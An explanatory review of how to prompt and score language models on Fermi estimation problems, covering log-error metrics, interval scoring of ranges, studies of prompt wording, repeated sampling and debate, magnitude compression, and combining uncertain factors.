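# Prompting language models to track orders of magnitude and to report uncertainty as ranges

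## Fermi problems, ranges and how both are scored

A Fermi problem, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a question whose answer someone has to estimate from rough factors because nobody can easily look it up or measure it. Such questions appear in quizzes, job interviews and science olympiads. People now also put them to language models, for example to estimate a market size or headcount when they can't find a published figure. Some instruct the model to keep track of the powers of ten and to give a range instead of a single number. Testing whether either instruction helps requires a way to measure error, both for single numbers and for ranges.

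The number of people in the air over Europe at any one moment could be given as 85,090, as "about 10^5" (a hundred thousand), or as "between 30,000 and 600,000, with 90% confidence". *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the first as its reference answer. It multiplies two rough factors, 1.27 million people airborne worldwide and 6.7% for Europe's share of the Earth, though the four significant digits may lead a reader to suppose that somebody counted. The second answer places the truth closer to 100,000 than to the neighbouring powers of ten, so between about 32,000 and 316,000, but gives no confidence level. The third attaches a probability to its bounds, which makes it possible to check, though only together with many other answers of the same kind, because a single miss proves little. If thirty out of a hundred 90% ranges missed,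 that would be strong evidence that the estimator's ranges are too narrow.

### Two instructions, two claims

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses a typical prompt for tracking orders of magnitude. The prompt asks the model to break the quantity into factors with units, tells it to "Track units and powers of ten carefully", and warns that a factor of ten too many or too few is the most common failure. To get ranges, *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasts about events in the news, asks for a "prediction interval (lower, median, upper)" at a probability that the experimenter fills in, usually 90%. Models sometimes offer ranges without being asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, when asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, answered 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million.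 It gave no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether such a range should contain the truth half the time or nearly always.

Telling a model to track orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is meant to make its estimates more accurate. Whether it does depends on where the errors come from. When a model multiplies a population by a rate and a fraction, its final error in orders of magnitude is the sum of the errors in the three factors, plus any mistake in the multiplication. Careful tracking can remove the multiplication mistake, but it can't correct a rate that the model guessed thirty times too high.

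The second instruction, to report uncertainty as a range, rests on the claim that ranges make uncertainty honest. This assumes that the model has some usable sense of how far off it may be, and that its bounds express it. An estimate can be a hundred times too high and still come with an honestly wide range that contains the truth, while an estimate with the right power of ten can have bounds so tight that they exclude it. Measuring only the accuracy of single numbers therefore doesn't test the ranges, or vice versa.

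### Counting errors in powers of ten

Plain subtraction is a poor measure of error for this kind of question. Suppose the truth is one million. An estimate of three million is off by two million, and an estimate of 1 is off by only 999,999, so subtraction ranks the absurd answer above the sensible one. Averages over many questions fare worse still, because the few questions with enormous answers swamp the rest. Ratios avoid both problems, and the logarithm turns ratios into distances. The signed log error is

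e = log10(estimate / truth)

An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one ten times too low has an error of −1. In the example, the estimate of three million has an error of +0.48 and the estimate of 1 has an error of −6. Keeping the sign is useful because the average of signed errors shows whether a model tends to estimate too high or too low. The size of an error is its absolute value.

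Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if it is within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the true value, a factor of about 3.2, and as catastrophic if it is off by more than 2, a factor of a hundred. This rule is safer than comparing exponents, because 9.9 × 10^5 and 1.0 × 10^6 have different exponents but differ by only one per cent. Even on a log scale, a few wildly wrong answers can dominate an average. Across the 15 models in their study, the median error was 1.86 orders of magnitude, the mean was 3.65 and the worst was 142. They therefore cap each error at 5 before averaging.

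An older measure, the Fermi score, comes from the marking of science olympiads, where contestants get full points for the right order of magnitude and lose a third of a point for each order they are off. Kalyan and colleagues made this continuous:

score = max(0, 1 − |log10(estimate / truth)| / 3)

A perfect answer scores 1, an answer off by a factor of ten 0.67, by a hundred 0.33, and by a thousand or more 0. The floor at 0 limits how much one very bad answer can lower an average, but it also hides how bad that answer was. When asked how many cigarettes have been smoked throughout history, one of the 2021 models answered 100, against a reference of about 10^15, and scored 0, the same as if it had been off by a factor of a thousand. The score also doesn't depend on the reasoning. On the question about people over Europe, the same model reached 100,000 by multiplying 10,000 airborne people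 by "10 stations in Europe", which is meaningless, and scored 0.98.

A useful baseline for Fermi scores is the score from giving every question the same answer. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 every time earned an average of 0.22 on realFP, the question set for which they devised the score. It has 928 questions from websites, quizzes and olympiads, with answers in SI units (metres, kilograms and so on), and 558 of the questions are reserved for testing. Of these test questions, 529 have a positive, finite number as their answer. Those answers range from 10^-29 to 10^90, though the middle half lie between roughly 60 and 40 million.

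The reference answers in realFP are themselves estimates, but for most purposes this matters little. The key to "How many litres of water does a school use each week?" multiplies 516 pupils by 18 litres a day by seven days, though pupils attend on only five. Using five days lowers the answer from 65,016 to 46,440 litres, a difference of 0.15 orders of magnitude, or 0.05 on the Fermi score. Some keys have larger errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which their models agreed with one another but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, and found 29 among the 529. Only four of these had an independently checkable value, and the models were right on all four; most of the others were badly posed questions. Kalyan and colleagues describe each of their worked solutions as only one possible way to reach an answer, and note that the questions lean heavily towards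 American culture.

A second set, of Science Olympiad questions, has an answer key that records only the power of ten. An exactly correct estimate of 8 × 10^5 is scored as 0.9 orders of magnitude too high, because the key lists 10^5. Average signed errors on that set therefore make any model seem more prone to overestimating than it is.

### Judging a range

Ranges are scored on coverage and sharpness. Coverage is the share of questions on which the range contains the true value. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are, measured on the log scale as the average of log10(upper / lower). Calibration is agreement between coverage and the stated confidence level, so ranges given at 90% should contain the truth about 90% of the time. The usual failure is overprecision, meaning ranges too narrow for their stated confidence, and all eleven models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested fell short of 90%.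 Coverage is a noisy measure when there are few questions. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster at 90%, chance alone moves it by about three percentage points either way on a hundred independent questions, and by about one point on a thousand.

Scoring ranges by coverage alone rewards ranges too wide to be useful. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" achieves perfect coverage. Requiring exactly 90% coverage does not solve the problem, because a forecaster could give an unlimited range on nine questions out of ten and a range that cannot contain the answer on the tenth, and so be perfectly calibrated while providing no information. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, a 2025 statistics paper, makes the general point that forecasts need calibration to be trustworthy, but checking it gives no direct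 way to tell which of two forecasts is better.

The interval score combines the two measures. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) presents it as the sum of two penalties, one for each bound. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so a 90% range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. L, U and T are the base-10 logarithms of the lower bound, the upper bound and the truth. The penalty on the lower bound is 0.05 per unit of distance between L and T when T is above L, as it should be 95% of the time, and 0.95 per unit when T is below L. The rates are reversed for the upper bound, with 0.95 per unit of distance between U and T when T is above U and 0.05 per unit when T is below U.

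If the truth lies inside the range, the penalties add up to 0.05(T − L) + 0.05(U − T), which is 0.05(U − L). If it lies below the range, they add up to 0.95(L − T) + 0.05(U − T), or, after rearranging, 0.05(U − L) + (L − T). A truth above the range gives the mirror image. Multiplying everything by 20 yields the usual form:

score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance from T to the nearest bound, if T lies outside)

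Lower scores are better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by 0.10, the probability assigned to values outside a 90% range. It would be 10 for an 80% range and 40 for a 95% range. If the true value is 10^6, four 90% ranges are scored as follows.

| Range | Width | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5.75 to 10^6.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10^5 to 10^7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^6.5 to 10^7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5 |
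| 1 to 10^12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The third range, from about 3.2 million to 10 million, is as narrow as the first but receives a heavy penalty for missing the truth by a factor of three. The last range, from one to a trillion, contains the truth but scores worst because it is too wide to be informative.

The factor of 20 also gives forecasters a reason to report the range they believe. If a forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance that the truth lies above the upper bound, raising that bound by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the penalty for width. It also removes 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 from the penalty if the truth does lie above, an expected reduction of 8% of 0.2, or 0.016, so the forecaster should raise the bound. At a 3% chance, the expected reduction would be only 0.006, and the forecaster should lower the bound instead. The two effects balance at exactly 5%. The same argument applies to the lower bound, so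 the best range to report runs from the forecaster's own 5% quantile to their 95% quantile. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The score remains proper when applied to logarithms, because taking logarithms preserves the order of values and therefore their quantiles. The score has no effect on a model answering a prompt and only lets an experimenter rank its ranges afterwards, although Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using it as a reward in training.

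Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, discusses the same log score, with the sign reversed and on a different scale, as a way of training people. One advantage is that the score does not depend on units, so a forecaster who converts inches to miles gets the same points. It cannot handle quantities that may be zero or negative, and Greenberg would use it only for positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. For the year of a twentieth-century event, ordinary distances work better. He also believes forecasters will find it odd that a true value at the edge of the range earns as many points as one in the middle. Comparing scores across studies also requires some care, because Qin and Andriushchenko do not state the base of their logarithm, and natural logarithms would make every score 2.3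 times as large as in the table above.

People can prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, recall an earlier experiment in which they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety per cent chose the first, which is wrong. If both are treated as 90% ranges, the narrow one also gets the better interval score, 0.54 against 0.78, because it missed by so little. Had the true number been 200, the narrow range would have scored about 2.5, worse than the wide one. Yaniv and Foster suspect that this preference pushes estimators towards narrow ranges, since listeners appreciate an informative answer at once and find out only later whether it was accurate.

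The ranges people give are too narrow. In the classic study, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which first appeared in 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, and the truth fell outside 42% of them. Warnings did not get people to widen their ranges enough, and Alpert and Raiffa doubted that telling people to spread their ranges out was enough, because the shortfall varied so much across questions and people. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges, the ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, and the median respondent would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found that people are aware of their lack of knowledge but do not know how to account for it in the probabilities they state.

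## Telling a model to keep track of powers of ten

Suppose someone asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 1.2 × 10^5 square kilometres, or 1.2 × 10^11 square metres, since a square kilometre is 10^6 square metres. A penny is 1.9 centimetres across, so it takes up a square of about 3.6 × 10^-4 square metres. Dividing the first area by the second gives 3.3 × 10^14 pennies. It is easy to take a square kilometre for a thousand square metres, because a kilometre is a thousand metres, and that mistake makes the answer a thousand times too low. Tracking units and powers of ten is meant to prevent such mistakes.

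People make these errors too. The question comes from a collection of Science Olympiad problems that Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues used in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), and the answer key gives 10^13, too low by a factor of about 30.

Careful tracking can't repair a badly guessed factor, so how much the instruction helps depends on how common such slips are.

### A short prompt and a careful one

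The closest test is part of Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of whether a team of language models estimates better than a single one. They put the 529 realFP questions to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and eleven had fewer than 15 billion. Most models answered each question about 350 times before seeing any other answers, and the total came to 2.51 million answers.

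Partway through, Fortuna and Bertalanič replaced their prompt with a longer one. The short prompt begins "Give your best order-of-magnitude estimate for this Fermi problem", followed by instructions to reason step by step and be concise. In the longer prompt, quoted in the previous section, they asked for factors with units and careful tracking of powers of ten. They also told the model to give each factor a rough round value and to aim to be within an order of magnitude.

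The table covers the six models for which they compare the two prompts. Errors are in orders of magnitude, capped at 5, and a positive signed error means the model overestimated on average.

| Model | Error, short prompt | Error, revised prompt | Difference (95% interval) | Signed error, short prompt | Signed error, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.99 | 2.63 | −0.37 (−0.46 to −0.28) | +1.31 | +0.88 |
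| Mistral 7B | 2.95 | 2.74 | −0.22 (−0.32 to −0.12) | +1.38 | +1.07 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.79 | 2.40 | −0.39 (−0.48 to −0.29) | +1.28 | +0.69 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2.20 | 2.13 | −0.06 (−0.13 to +0.01) | +0.56 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.16 | 2.08 | −0.08 (−0.16 to +0.01) | +0.33 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.10 | 2.04 | −0.06 (−0.13 to +0.01) | +0.40 | +0.19 |
| Average of the six | 2.53 | 2.34 | −0.20 (−0.24 to −0.15) | +0.88 | +0.55 |

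The average error fell by 0.20 orders of magnitude, and the interval excludes zero by a wide margin. The gain is still small for anyone who needs a usable number, because the error only fell from a factor of about 340 (2.53 orders of magnitude) to a factor of about 220 (2.34), while the prompt sets a target of ten. When Fortuna and Bertalanič later ran all 15 models with the revised prompt alone, the models got the order of magnitude right on 14% to 34% of questions, depending on the model, and 31% to 57% of the answers were off by more than a factor of a hundred.

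Only the three weakest models improved clearly. For the three stronger models, the intervals include zero, though all three estimates are in the same direction.

The signed errors suggest that the longer, revised prompt mainly led models to answer with smaller numbers, which helps a model that overestimates badly and does little for the others. With the short prompt, the three weakest models overestimated by more than a factor of ten on average, and the revised prompt lowered their answers by 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude. Qwen3 8B's answers fell by 0.44 orders of magnitude, but they had been only 0.33 too high, and its accuracy hardly changed. Phi-4's answers did not fall at all. Better tracking of powers of ten should reduce errors in both directions, since a model can gain a power of ten as easily as lose one. The pattern doesn't look like that, but six models are too few to settle the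 matter.

### Other explanations for the gain

Besides the sentence about powers of ten, the revised prompt prescribes factors, round values and units, and sets an accuracy target. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement. The short prompt already asks for an "order-of-magnitude estimate", so every model had some hint about scale.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also collected the two sets of answers on different dates, using the short prompt up to 21 July 2026 and the revised one from 23 July. The dates probably matter little, because the models were fixed files and the same program scored all the answers. They would be a serious concern for a commercial model behind an interface, which the company can change without notice. The small number of runs is a slightly bigger concern than the dates, since each model had only one or two per prompt. The intervals account for the choice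 of questions but not for variation between runs.

The order in which the models had to write their answers is a more serious problem. Both prompts require the final number first, then a confidence from 0 to 100, and then the reasoning. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Fortuna and Bertalanič had also switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model writes out a long working before it answers. So if a model kept to the required format, it listed its factors after giving its estimate, and they could not have shaped it.

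The instruction may still have influenced the model's internal computation before it wrote the first digit. But the experiment then measures how a hint about factors and exponents affects a guess made without written working. Giving the same instruction in a chat and letting the model write out its working first is a different request, and it could help more (or less, if the model would have set out its factors anyway). Anyone who wants the tracking to have an effect should at least ask for the working before the answer.

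Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried a prompt that told the model to reason strictly in powers of ten. They report its results only together with those of four other instructions about units, and all five were added to a prompt that left the multiplication to a calculator. Together, the five made errors 0.12 orders of magnitude larger, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.31, so we learn almost nothing about the effect of the powers-of-ten instruction alone. A clean test would use two prompts that are identical except for the sentence about powers of ten, with the working before the answer.

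### Older models and newer ones

In an earlier study, *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of detail in the prompt. They gave 556 realFP questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using three levels of prompt. The lowest level gave no directions beyond the question, the middle level added a goal and a list of sub-tasks, and the highest level also added guidance on what a good answer should look like. They measured the results with the Fermi score, on which 1 is perfect.

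| Model | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.439 | 0.469 | 0.460 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved at each step, while the other two models did best at the middle level. GPT-4 Turbo's total gain of 0.034 corresponds to about 0.1 orders of magnitude, or somewhat more if many answers scored zero, because an answer can get closer to the correct value and still score zero.

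Liu and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, but they report that GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across questions, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.017. If the two prompts had been tested on different questions, the gain would be only about one and a half times its standard error. Because the questions were the same, the gain's standard error is probably smaller, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

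Their breakdown by question type raises a further doubt. At the highest level of detail, GPT-4 scored 0.568 on the 252 questions they class as standard and 0.499 on the other 304. The weighted average of those scores is 0.530, but they report an overall score of 0.500. The discrepancy, which may come from separate runs, is nearly as large as the effect.

The prompts were also an odd mixture. Liu and colleagues had each model write its own prompt for every question, following a definition of the level. The question in their printed example is how many golf balls, dropped into the oceans, would displace enough water to submerge all the land. The sub-tasks include finding the density of a golf ball, which doesn't affect the displacement once the ball sinks. The highest level adds two sample calculations, one assuming that a ball has a volume of 40 cubic centimetres and the other that it displaces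 only 20. Nothing in the example mentions powers of ten. At most, the study shows that more detailed directions may have helped an older model slightly.

Supplying facts improves scores much more than giving detailed directions does. In *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse* (2023), Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 Turbo five examples and had it write small programs to answer realFP questions. It scored 0.52 with all the necessary facts in the prompt, 0.32 when they mixed in irrelevant facts, and 0.23 with no facts. Part of the drop came from programs that failed to run, which made up 42% of the total with no facts and 30% with all of them. Even so, the difference of 0.29 between having all the facts and having none is more than eight times what GPT-4 gained from more detailed directions. This fits the idea that models lack the right inputs more often than they mishandle the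 exponents.

All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of prompts with and without the instruction for the frontier models of late 2026. Fortuna and Bertalanič list frontier, closed and reasoning models among those they did not test. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) describes a May 2026 run in which a frontier model answered the realFP questions and was instructed to show its reasoning. This measures the model's accuracy but doesn't by itself show what any instruction contributes. The software company TextQL reported on its blog that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better Fermi estimates than GPT-4, scoring 93.7% against 86.9% on a measure it calls practical accuracy, and suggested that this was because Claude could think at length before answering. The two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence even for that explanation.

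It is unclear whether this instruction helps current reasoning models. They write out their working before they answer, which gives them a chance to track powers of ten that was missing in the test by Fortuna and Bertalanič. But they are also good at arithmetic and probably keep track of units without being told, so there are fewer slips to prevent.

### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Asking a model the same question many times makes it possible to see which of its errors could be slips. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the signed log error of each answer into three parts:

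error = overall bias + item-level error + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error across all questions. The item-level error is the additional error the model makes every time it answers a particular question. The residual is the variation between its answers to the same question.

For example, a model might overestimate by 0.5 orders of magnitude across all questions. On one question, whose true answer is 10,000, it overestimates by a further 1.5, perhaps because it uses a rate thirty times too high. Asked three times, it answers 500,000, 1 million and 2 million. The base-10 logarithms of these answers are 5.7, 6.0 and 6.3, and the logarithm of the true answer is 4, so the errors are 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3. Subtracting the overall bias of 0.5 and the item-level error of 1.5 leaves residuals of −0.3, 0 and +0.3.

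The three logarithms average 6.0, or 1 million. The residuals have cancelled, but the estimate is still 2.0 orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, too high. The single answers were off by the same amount on average, so asking three times did not improve the estimate. Without bias or item-level error, the same residuals would have produced answers of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, and averaging their logarithms would have given the true value, 10,000.

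To see how much each part matters, Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the variance of the item-level errors with the average variance of the residuals. The overall bias is the same on every question, so it adds nothing to the variance. The item-level errors made up 0.906 of the total variance for the median model, with a range of 0.79 to 0.99 across the 15 models. On the Science Olympiad questions, the median was 0.887.

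Two results count against the revised prompt's warning that a lost or extra factor of ten is the most common failure. First, a slip that happens in one answer but not the next is part of the residual, which accounts for only about 9% of the variance. If such slips were the main problem, repeated answers would probably disagree much more than they do, although a model could also make the same slip every time, which would count as item-level error. Second, the estimates got worse with a version of the prompt in which a calculator multiplied the model's factors.

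Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether models can find such slips, because it gave them an answer to check. Fortuna and Bertalanič showed each model its first answer and told it to look for concrete mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic, mixed-up units, lost or added powers of ten, or factors it had clearly misjudged. The model was told to fix any mistake it found and otherwise keep its estimate. After two rounds of this, the error of the teams' combined answers had fallen by 0.029 orders of magnitude (interval 0.015 to 0.043), a factor of about 1.07. The study had no version without the list of mistakes, so this small gain could come from the second and third attempts alone.

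### Averaging thirty answers, and debate

The share of item-level error determines how much anyone can gain by asking again. With an overall bias μ, item-level variance A and residual variance B, the expected squared error of the average of N answers is

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. If A is 0.906 and B is 0.094, averaging thirty answers lowers the total from 1 to 0.909. Thirty answers to the same question are then equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

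The measured gains are just as small. Combining thirty answers reduced the capped error, compared with a single answer, by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at most. It did not reduce the error for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that the error would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on every question.

The researchers had sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which keeps answers fairly uniform and may have limited how much the models varied. Raising it to 1.0 for four models more than quadrupled the spread within teams of ten, from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but changed the error of the combined estimates by only 0.005, because the answers still varied around the same wrong value.

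*Probing LLM World Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models 15 questions about how many marbles, M&M's or coins fit into various containers, and took the median of thirty answers. For Llama 2 70B, the average error was 29.16 with a single answer given without random sampling and 0.49 with the median. For GPT-4, the errors were almost the same, at 1.04 and 1.00.

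Part of the contrast comes from how they measured error. They divided the difference between estimate and truth by the truth, so an estimate a thousand times too high counts as 999, while one a thousand times too low counts as just under 1. A few absurdly high answers can produce an average of 29, and taking the median removes their effect. The rest of the contrast is a real difference between models. When Fortuna and Bertalanič put the same 15 questions to their own models, the median gain from thirty answers was 2.1%, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gained 21.7%. Its item-level share on these questions was only 0.19, so most of its error varied from one answer to the next.

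A user can easily check a model's estimate by asking the same question several times. If the results differ widely, taking the median is worthwhile, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right.

Letting models discuss their answers doesn't change this. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of the same model answer a question, look at one another's answers and revise them twice. The spread within the teams fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up giving the same number on at least half of the questions. But the standard deviation of the item-level errors was 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after the debate.

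The average error fell from 2.281 for a single answer to 2.251 for five combined answers and 2.233 after the debate. The debate reduced the error by 2.1% compared with a single answer, but required generating fifteen times as much text. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others did at least as well, so the small gain seems to come from the extra attempts.

In the debates, the software that passed answers between models misread some that were written in scientific notation, and in 22.5% of the teams at least one model saw a wrong number. Leaving those teams out changes the total gain only from 2.1% to 2.2%. Still, anyone who extracts numbers from a model's output automatically should check how the program reads "3.2 × 10^7", because this step can also lose a factor of ten.

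Combining different models helps a little more, though different models tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than single-model teams, but it was not clearly better than the best of the five. None of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team of only copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b.

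Changing the estimation method may help more than asking for extra care. With a team of five different models, Fortuna and Bertalanič used five prompts instead of the revised prompt alone. The five included the revised prompt, and others told the model to compare the quantity with a similar one it knows or to work backwards from the units of the answer. The error of the combined estimates fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude, and the variance of the item-level errors fell by 10%. The result is not statistically significant after correcting for the six such changes tested (p = 0.089), but it is worth testing further.

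### Too high for small quantities, too low for large ones

Part of the item-level error depends on the size of the quantity. On average, all 15 models overestimated quantities below 10^6 and underestimated those above 10^9, which Fortuna and Bertalanič call magnitude compression. They fitted a straight line to each model's typical signed error against the logarithm of the true value, leaving out the 43 questions with the most extreme answers. All the lines slope downwards, by between 0.21 and 0.48 per order of magnitude, and the median model's line crosses zero at 10^6.3, or about two million.

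The line for the quantized (numerically compressed) version of Qwen2.5 72B has a typical slope, −0.37, and crosses zero at a true value of 10^5.6. When the true value is a thousand, the estimate on this line is 0.37 × 2.6 = 0.96 orders of magnitude too high, or about nine times the true value. When the true value is a trillion, the estimate is 0.37 × 6.4 = 2.4 orders of magnitude too low, a factor of more than 200. Each time the true value grows tenfold, the estimate grows only about fourfold.

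A user who tried to undo this by making the large estimates larger and the small ones smaller would make them less accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the best straight-line correction from estimate to truth, its slope was below one, so it pulled extreme estimates further towards the middle. A model that answers "a trillion" has often overestimated, and the user, who doesn't know the true value, cannot tell such cases from those in which the quantity really is that large or larger. The correction reduced the error of single answers by 2.7% for the median model by removing the overall bias, but left the item-level errors as large as before.

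Although compression is regular, the straight line that describes it accounts for only 17% of the item-level variance in the median model. With this trend removed, the errors of different models on the same questions still correlate at 0.60 to 0.69. The models may share gaps in their training text, or the questions may be misleading. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the shared error, since removing the 29 suspect questions changes its average by only 5.3%.

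In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in models' hidden states, the long lists of values a model computes internally as it reads. They gave six small models numbers of very different sizes, found the direction along which the hidden states varied most, and measured the gaps between successive powers of ten along it. On an ordinary number line, each gap is ten times the one before, while on a logarithmic one all the gaps are equal. In Mistral 7B the gaps were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.05 between each gap and the one before. In Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-2 the gaps shrank as the numbers grew, with ratios between 0.54 and 0.83. But the result depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead used the direction that best predicted a number's value, the ratios ranged from 1.15 to almost 15.

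*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) also found logarithmic spacing, for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the spacing did not predict ability. Mistral 7B had it but got only 50% right, the same as guessing, when asked which of two numbers was larger. Cacioli also shifted the hidden states along the direction that encodes size, to test whether this changed the models' comparisons. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, the shift had about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction. Where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. A model can evidently represent numbers on a logarithmic scale without using that scale to compare them.

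The comparison with human perception, which motivates much of this research, also has limits. In people and animals, the internal signal for a quantity becomes noisier as the quantity grows. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up on the same kind of models, found that the hidden states for larger numbers varied slightly less from sentence to sentence.

A more basic problem with this explanation is that a logarithmic scale gives every power of ten the same room, so it doesn't explain why models would overestimate thousands and underestimate trillions. Fortuna and Bertalanič already measured the compression on a logarithmic scale. To explain it, the internal scale would have to squeeze large numbers even more tightly than a logarithmic scale does, as it seems to in three of the six models that AlQuabeh and colleagues examined, and the models would have to use that scale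 when they estimate. These experiments also concern numbers that the model reads in a prompt, whereas a Fermi problem requires the model to produce a number it hasn't been given.

Ignorance would produce the same pattern. An estimator who has little idea of the answer will tend to pick a middling number, which is too high when the true value is small and too low when it is large. If ignorance causes the compression, models that know more should show less of it. On the Science Olympiad questions, the two most accurate models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6 27B, had slopes of only −0.06 and −0.00, while several weaker models had slopes steeper than −0.35. But Mistral 7B, among the least accurate, had a slope of only −0.12, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

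## Carrying ranges through a calculation

Suppose someone wants to know how much bread a city's restaurant customers leave uneaten each day. They multiply the number of restaurants by the customers each one serves, the share of customers who get bread, and the amount each of those customers leaves. They give each of the four factors a 90% range, from a third of its middle value to three times that value.

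| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 667 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Customers per restaurant per day | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Share of customers who get bread | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Grams left by each of them | 6.7 | 20 | 60 |
| Product, in kilograms per day | 8.9 | 720 | 58,320 |

The middle values multiply to 720 kilograms. The low values multiply to about 9 kilograms and the high values to about 58 tonnes, each a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) away from the middle result.

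That range is far too wide for 90% if the errors are independent, meaning that knowing the error in one factor doesn't help predict the errors in the others. Each factor has a 5% chance of lying above its upper bound, so the chance that all four do is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. Usually some factors are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

Independent errors add in quadrature, which means that the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Since the factors are multiplied, the errors have to be combined on the log scale, where each range extends log10(3) = 0.477 either way. Plain addition gives 4 × 0.477 = 1.91, the factor of 81. Quadrature gives √(4 × 0.477²) = 0.954, a factor of 9, so the 90% range for the bread runs from 80 to 6,480 kilograms. The quadrature result is exact if each factor is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell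 curve. The range from plain addition would then contain the truth 99.9% of the time.

*Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* (Grilo, 2024) makes the same point with three factors whose upper bounds are each 100 times their lower bounds. Multiplying all the lower bounds together, and all the upper bounds together, gives a range whose top is a million times its bottom, but if the factors are independent, the ratio is only about 2,900.

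When the ranges differ in width, the widest one largely determines the uncertainty of the result. If one factor is known to within a factor of 10 and three to within a factor of 2, combining them in quadrature gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 13. Looking up the three better-known factors exactly would only reduce that to 10, so the time is better spent on the least certain factor.

A sum of independent quantities can have a smaller percentage uncertainty than its inputs. For example, the sum of four equal, independent quantities, each good to ±10%, is good to ±5%. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) includes an instruction to models that if the inputs are good to ±10%, "the output can't be more precise than ±10%". That holds for a product of independent factors, but not for a sum like this one.

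### Shared assumptions and forgotten factors

The factors in a real estimate are rarely independent. If the estimator inferred both the number of restaurants in a city and the number of customers in each from a belief about how often people there eat out, a mistake in that belief makes both factors too high or both too low. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), a standard guide for laboratories, therefore treats correlated and uncorrelated inputs separately.

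If n factors have equally wide ranges and every pair of log errors has correlation r, the answer's range on the log scale is √(n + n(n − 1)r) times as wide as a single factor's. In the bread example, a correlation of 0 gives a factor of 9 either way, 0.2 gives 16, 0.5 gives 32, and 1 gives the full 81. Grilo allows multiplying the extremes only when the factors are perfectly or very highly correlated. Errors can also be negatively correlated, which narrows the range. For example, counting every snack bar as a restaurant raises the number of restaurants but lowers the average number of customers per restaurant.

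A language model that supplies all the factors may introduce an error that they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models tend to overestimate small quantities. They measured this on whole answers, but if it also holds for single factors, the product of several small factors will tend to be too high.

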